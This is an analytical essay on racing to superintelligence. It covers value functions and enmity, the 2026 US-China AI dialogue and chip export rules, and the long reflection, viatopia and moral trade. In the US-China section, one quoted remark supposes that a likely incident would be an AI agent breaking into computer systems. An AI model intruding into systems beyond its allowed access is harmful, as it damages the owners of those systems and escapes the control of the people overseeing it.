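Enmity, e, depends on how much a victor would leave to the others and on how value grows with influence. Suppose there are two teams and the winner is sure to leave the loser 10% of influence. Then e is 0.9 with linear value and 0.68 with square-root value. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, the chance of disaster is 44% with linear value and 27% with square-root value. With the bounded function, 10% of influence is almost as good as all of it, so e is almost 0 and both teams take full precautions. An offer to share the benefits, as in Amodei's entente, could therefore make the race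 safer, but only if the rival believes it.

The model leaves out war, theft and any chance to renegotiate, and it ends the race at the first AI. It shows how competition can make reasonable people reckless, but its percentages do not estimate the actual danger.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

On 25 September 2026, after a state visit by the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China and a channel for warning each other about incidents. China's statement, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the American one, calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". President Donald Trump and his officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the two names differ less than they seem to. Neither statement limits the AI that either country may build.

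An incident channel needs agreed rules about what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Chris McGuire, a former official of the National Security Council, said the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

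In November, before another summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences, as Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported.

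On 16 November the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and exempts companies headquartered in the United States. China threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

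Bessent said after the meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. China's state news agency reported that Xi had called for joint work to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China promised more cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

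Neither government has used these talks to propose slowing down. Trump wrote in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that America would keep its lead over China and everyone else. Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking it. Washington is pursuing a lead while trying to prevent accidents and misunderstandings. The measures so far would do little to calm a race because they don't reduce the advantage of winning or show whether anyone is holding back.

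### Do states behave as if value were concave?

Taken literally, Trump's slogan describes a value function with a single step at the top, where victory is worth 1 and everything else 0. A state with that function would prefer even a tiny chance of winning to a guaranteed half share. Defensive realism, the theory of international relations that Katzke and Futerman use, puts the step much lower, because it holds that states want enough power to be safe and care little about more. If a 10% share makes a state secure, the agreement is worth nearly 1 to it and the race only 0.20. Many advocates of racing say they want security, not empire. If so, they should prefer an agreement they can enforce.

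The evidence from states' choices is mixed. The United States might ultimately win a war with China, but Katzke and Futerman observe that it is not willing to lose a major city to do so. This fits concave value, but it also fits linear value if the loss of a city would outweigh the gain from victory. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining ground, which suggests that it either considered the rival's gain very bad or thought the risk was low.

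The 2026 agreements are weak evidence about how quickly value diminishes for either side, because a warning channel requires almost no concessions and protects against accidents that neither side wants. Export controls are also ambiguous, since a cautious government may want a lead for protection and an ambitious one may want it for dominance. Trump suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, which would fit either motive.

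A better test is how the share a state demands changes with its chance of winning. A state with a chance p of winning should accept a share of p if its value is linear, and p² if its value follows a square root. If the chance falls from 80% to 40%, the linear state's demand falls by half, from 80% to 40%, and the square-root state's falls by three quarters, from 64% to 16%. Fear of catastrophe lowers both demands but does not change these proportions, since it multiplies p by the same factor each time. The test can't be precise, because governments do not publish their odds and rarely bargain over percentages of the future. But when its lead shrinks, a government with concave value should become much more willing to compromise, and one with linear value only somewhat more.

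The clearest sign would be a leading state giving up part of its lead in return for certainty. If a state with a 70% chance of winning everything accepted a half share, it would either have concave value or believe that the race had more than a 29% chance of ending in catastrophe. A weaker state accepting a generous offer would not be evidence either way, because it would accept under any of the value functions used here.

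Leaders may also value outcomes differently from their countries. Roussel and colleagues note that American parties compete for the presidency every four years, which can reward short-term decisions that harm the country later. Trump has about two years left in office. A president who wants a victory before leaving might gamble with a lead when trading it for a lasting agreement would be better for the country.

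## Keeping options open: why linear value can also favour caution

Humanity may have a long time to make its largest decisions, and some philosophers want it to postpone them until people understand them better. Waiting seems to suit people with concave value, who have preferred the surer option in most of the examples so far. People with linear value can also have good reasons to wait, even though they would give up a guaranteed 1% of all resources for a 5% chance of everything.

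### The long reflection and viatopia

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. People first reach existential security, a state in which the risk of existential catastrophe is low and stays low. They then spend a long reflection working out which future would be best, before they try to achieve it. During the reflection they would put off irreversible steps, such as spreading to other stars. Ord wrote of a reflection lasting centuries or more, and others have suggested tens of thousands of years. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, a critical online essay, quotes an interview in which MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people debating for 10,000 years.

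In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) proposes a broader aim called viatopia, a halfway stage in which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even though nobody yet knows what that future would look like. The long reflection would be one kind of viatopia, but a viatopia need not last long, because superintelligence could do an enormous amount of thinking in a short time. MacAskill compares people who aim for viatopia to lost travellers, who may not know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

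People would first build up what MacAskill calls societal primary goods, which help a society whatever its aims. These might include wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid wars and a very low risk of catastrophe. People would also need decision-making processes in which better arguments win over time, and enough stability that nobody could easily overturn those processes. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) lists some nearer steps, including slowing the explosion in AI capabilities, which a country could do if it had a large lead or an agreement with its competitors.

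MacAskill also defines a viatopia exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. This standard is demanding if value is linear. A society certain to fill the Milky Way with happy people, but to go no further, would miss it by a factor of ten billion. On some bounded views, common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 of the best feasible future, so a society certain to reach it is already a viatopia.

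By this definition, a person with linear value should prefer a viatopia to any gamble that offers less than an even chance of the best future and otherwise ends in extinction. But an attempt to reach a viatopia might fail. Suppose it has a probability s of producing a society worth 0.5, and otherwise produces nothing of value. The attempt is better than a 30% chance of the best future only if s is above 60%.

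### What people gain by choosing later

Suppose again that a group can lock in its values now, with a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of a future with no value. When the same choice came up earlier, waiting was exactly as good as locking in if it had a 10% chance of leading to the best future. If people learn more while they wait, that chance might be 20%, with a 70% chance of a future a quarter as good and a 10% chance of nothing. With linear value, waiting is then worth

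0.20 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.375,

which is more than the 0.30 for locking in. With square-root value, waiting is worth 0.55, and with the bounded function 1 − e^(−500x) it is worth 0.90.

Nearly half of waiting's value of 0.375 comes from the decent future that people reach if they never find the best one. If that future were worth less than a seventh of the best, waiting would be worth less than 0.30 and the group should lock in. A decent future confined to one solar system would add almost nothing. The example therefore favours waiting only because it assumes that people who fail to find the best future will still use a large part of the universe well.

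Option value can also favour waiting without that assumption, if the group can still act at the end. Suppose the group gives its favourite values a 30% chance of being right, and thinks reflection has a 50% chance of revealing the right values, whatever they are. If reflection succeeds, the group adopts what it has learned. If reflection fails, the group locks in its favourite values, as it would have without reflecting. Its chance of the best future rises from 30% to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 65%. Whether value is linear or concave, free information cannot make an expected-value maximiser worse off, because they can always ignore it.

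Few groups could wait on those terms, because a group that shares power during the reflection may not be able to act on its conclusions, and one that keeps all the power has already moved some way towards lock-in.

MacAskill thinks there is a lot to learn about ethics, since even Aristotle, who thought hard about it, defended slavery. In remarks reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill concludes that people should put a lot of weight on keeping their options open and finding out more about what is right.

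### Aiming at a narrow target

The smaller the range of excellent futures, the less likely a plan made today is to reach one. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) assumes that few futures capture most of the achievable value, as the product-of-factors model implied. A great future could still be likely. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to build them. MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would be worth less than 1% of the best possible on average. After working through arguments of this kind, he raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%.

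A narrow target is a strong reason not to choose now, but it also makes waiting less likely to succeed. Reflection helps a person with linear value only if people come to agree on the right aim and want to pursue it, or can trade with those who do. Forethought doubts that most people will agree. Today they agree on the value of health and wealth, which serve nearly any goal, but this agreement may end once everyone has plenty of both. Two people who set off from the same place in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Even people who all want the greatest total happiness would have to agree on which experiences are happiest and what kinds of minds can have them.

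If there is a moral truth that everyone could discover, people might find it so alien that they would refuse to act on it or prefer not to learn it. If there is no such truth, Forethought sees little reason for people with different starting points to end up with the same values.

Forethought offers a calculation to people who might seek power for themselves because they expect no agreement. Suppose that values never converge, and that a person starts with a billionth of all power. If they multiplied it a hundredfold over a lifetime, the future would be worth only a millionth of what it would be under their complete control. Suppose instead that values would converge under good conditions, that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and that its future would be worth 10% of the best possible if it did. Raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 would then achieve as much, and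 Forethought thinks a dedicated person could do better than that.

The calculation is convincing when applied to most people, but less so for the head of a government or a leading AI company, who might multiply their power far more than a hundredfold. For them, the case for restraint depends on how likely they are to be wrong and on everyone else's right to a say.

### How much danger a delay may add

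The loss from waiting itself is tiny. As the universe expands, galaxies move beyond humanity's reach, and Ord estimates that this removes about one part in five billion of humanity's potential each year. With linear value, 10,000 years of reflection would therefore lose two parts in a million, and a million years would lose 0.02%. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of up to 50 million years, compared with 10 million in Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*.

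The danger during the wait matters far more. Let c be the value of locking in now, w the value of waiting if nothing goes wrong, R the chance that something ruins the wait, and f the value of the future if it does. Waiting is better when (1 − R) × w + R × f > c, which means that

R < (w − c) / (w − f).

In the example, c is 0.30, w is 0.375 and f is 0, so a person with linear value can accept a risk of up to 20% from waiting. If locking in would leave some of the same dangers, only the extra risk from waiting counts.

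Ord has put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. At that rate, the total risk would reach 20% after about 120 years. At one in a hundred, his estimate for the twentieth century, it would take about 2,200 years. Keeping the total under 20% through a 10,000-year reflection would require a risk below 0.22% per century, which is why Ord wants people to reach safety first. In one of his examples, the risk starts at 1% a century and falls by a tenth each century. The total risk over all time is then under 10%, so the person in the example could wait as long as they liked.

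People's values may also drift during the wait. Forethought warns that competition, rather than deliberate choice, might determine what people pursue, and that some ideas might spread because they are catchy rather than true. Suppose this drift makes people stop looking for the best future, so the 20% chance of reaching it becomes an extra 20% chance of the decent one. The table shows how much risk of ruin each person can then accept.

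| Chance that values drift | Linear | Square root | Bounded, 1 − e^(−500x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 45% | 67% |
| 25% | 11% | 43% | 67% |
| 50% | none | 40% | 67% |
| 100% | lock in now | 33% | 67% |

The person with the bounded function doesn't mind drift, because they value a decent future as much as the best one. The person with linear value is waiting mainly to find something much better, so they should stop waiting once drift becomes more likely than not.

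The order reverses when people have to choose between a slower, more reflective course and simply carrying on, with no gamble available. Brobin quotes an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best. Raising the 10% to 12.5% would be as good as removing all risk to survival. Linear value can therefore favour waiting even when waiting makes survival less likely. By the same arithmetic, a person with linear value who thought reflection would double the 10% should accept a fall in the chance of survival from 80% to just over 40%. Someone who thinks survival already brings 90% of the best could accept a fall no further than 72%, even if reflection led to the best possible future.

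### Trading one galaxy for the rest

People who value resources linearly and people who value them with diminishing returns want different things, so both can gain from a settlement. Forethought imagines a society in which most people have common-sense moral views and a smaller group wants the greatest total welfare. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the minority takes all the other reachable galaxies. The minority gives up one galaxy in 20 billion, and the majority gets nearly everything it cares about. If they fought over the universe at even odds, the expected value for each side would be only half that of the future it considers best.

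People with different aims can also trade by pursuing both aims in the same place. If some people cared only about bliss and others mainly about wisdom, they could build one society whose members have both. If each group valued that society at 90% of its ideal, both would do better than if they split resources equally.

Two groups that both have linear value gain much less from trade. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but believe in different gods. Nobody can worship both gods at once, so neither can gain much by trading with the other, although they agree with each other more than either does with an environmentalist.

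The gains for a person with linear value therefore depend on how many others share that view. Such views are unusual today, but they may become common once people are rich enough to satisfy their other wants. Forethought's rough guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with nearly linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in a hundred is an altruist, altruists might hold about a tenth of what the linear groups divide among themselves. A linear altruist would prefer that to a 5% chance of total control, but not to a 30% chance.

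Forethought also points out that the timing of a bargain matters. Suppose someone's value is 0.9 × (1 − e^(−500x)) + 0.1x, where x is their share of all resources. They care most about getting a modest share but always want more. If they had a 50% chance of winning everything and otherwise got nothing, they would accept a guaranteed 0.16% or so instead. Once they own 2% for certain, they would demand about half of the rest to give up an even chance of winning it. People with linear value therefore have a reason to bargain early, which conflicts with waiting until everyone is rich and well informed. The parties could agree early on how to divide resources and let each group decide later how to use its share, but the division would be hard to change.

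Threats could undo these gains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources carrying out threats, and each unit spent that way does a hundred times as much harm as a unit does good elsewhere. The harm would cancel all the good. Forethought thinks it is worth giving up a lot to prevent such threats. If people prevent them, Forethought expects trade to bring a mostly great future on every kind of moral view it considers except the linear ones. Trade thus gives linear and concave reasoners a better reason to cooperate with each other than it gives linear reasoners among themselves.

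### When linear value still favours the gamble

A rival may act while the group in the example waits. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival locks in its own values. If the group thinks the rival's future would be worth nothing, it can wait up to four years. If that future would be worth a fifth as much as the best one, the group can wait up to ten years. If it would be worse than extinction, with a value of −0.3, the group can wait only two.

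Any group that believes its window is closing has a reason to act first, and when there are many groups, the most alarmed one decides for all of them, which is known as the unilateralist's curse. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* argues further that if everyone knows the first to break an agreement to wait will gain by it, everyone expects someone to break it, and nobody has a reason to keep waiting. This assumes that being first is worth more than the benefits of reflection. A person with linear value who expected to find a far better future by waiting would not break the agreement just for an early start, but might do so to avoid losing everything to someone else.

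A settlement can also rule out the best uses of resources. Forethought notes that under majority rule, the majority could ban activities that it does not value but a minority values highly. A peaceful world that permanently banned large populations of digital minds would be almost worthless to someone with linear value who thought creating them was the best use of resources. The combined probability of all these dangers has to stay within the same 20%. Three independent dangers of 7% each have a combined probability of just under 20%, but at 8% each the total is about 22%.

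Hanson (2021), in *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, argues that the reflection might never end, because a regime able to prevent every large change for centuries could continue for ever. People with a very low ceiling on value might not object, since to them a safe society in one solar system is nearly as good as anything could be. For people with linear value, an endless reflection loses almost as much as extinction, so they would want a fixed date or condition for ending it.

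### Can anyone build a viatopia?

Critics doubt that people could reach the long reflection without first making the choices they are supposed to postpone. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* gives nuclear war as an example. Removing that danger might require a world government, which is the sort of irreversible decision that people should think about first. The same is true of enhancing human intelligence to reflect better. *Long reflection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, reports the objection that reducing risk and keeping moral options open conflict at every step, so they cannot be separate stages.

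This is a good objection to a strict sequence of stages. But when people give up some options for some safety, they can still judge whether the trade is worthwhile, using a test like the threshold for R. MacAskill, for example, told Wiblin that it is not insane to want a single powerful actor to guide humanity through a dangerous period, but that any one actor probably has the wrong moral views and would reflect less once nobody could push back. He therefore accepts some danger in return for spreading power widely.

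*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* also objects that hundreds of generations would have to sacrifice their own interests for distant descendants, perhaps under an authoritarian government. Shortening the reflection would help. The essay cites estimates that all human thought so far took about 10^36 computing operations and that a planet-sized computer could do 10^42 a second. But people would still have to build that computer, and they might make the fateful choices while doing so.

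Other critics find viatopia too vague. In a comment on MacAskill's essay, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. Another commenter, Simon, asked when aiming for viatopia would lead to different actions from protopianism, which means fixing the most urgent problems one at a time. MacAskill suggests one case, the choice between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to become wiser and safer. He says protopianism might favour the quick gains, but he does not say which course leads to viatopia.

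Simon also suggested that well-regulated competitive markets might be a viatopia. Ord replied that economic theory guarantees only that nobody in such a market can gain without someone else losing, which is compatible with one person thriving while eight billion live in misery. Simon agreed that redistribution would be needed too. Careful people can disagree about whether a familiar institution qualifies, which is a weakness of the concept. The formal definition does not settle these disagreements, because nobody can measure whether a society is worth half of a guaranteed best future.

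Reflection itself may be the hardest problem. In the same discussion, Wei Dai pointed out that people disagree about which arguments are better, so a society cannot simply arrange for the better ones to win. He thinks most people lack the ability or philosophical training to improve their values by reflection, and that AI may make matters worse. He saw no solution without a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that was convincing enough for everyone to accept. Trade reduces the need for agreement, since groups can exchange resources without accepting each other's arguments. But they would still have to agree on the rules of exchange, and a person with linear value would still need some group to find the right aim.

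Tristan Katz objected to offering any positive vision while superintelligence is so dangerous. He thought MacAskill should say plainly that the priority is to delay it until people can make it safe. Another commenter, Jonas Hallgren, replied that this assumes people can delay it. He added that people find it easier to act towards something good than to avoid something bad.

### Openness as a lock-in

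Protecting a society's openness also locks something in. MacAskill wants arrangements that nobody can easily overturn, and these would stop people who believe the whole world must follow one faith from bringing that about. Hanson adds that preventing every change except those needed for philosophical discussion would transform society, including its attitudes to change. If the philosopher Isaiah Berlin was right that some genuine values exclude one another, there may be no single answer for the reflection to find. If there is none, a society that waited for one would be choosing a life of openness and reflection for its own sake.

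MacAskill told Wiblin that a viatopia would be like the convention that wrote the US Constitution, which fixed a process of deliberation and left room for experiment. This reply is partly fair, because people can correct mistakes through a process but not once they have fixed a result. However, the process would not be neutral, since whoever sets the rules decides who votes, which arguments count and how long the discussion lasts.

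One reader of Forethought's newsletter wanted to go further and keep the future provisional for ever, so that no generation could settle on an ideal that later proved narrow. Someone with linear value would lose little from this if each generation could use most of the universe well while revising its aims, but would lose nearly everything if staying open meant leaving the stars unused.
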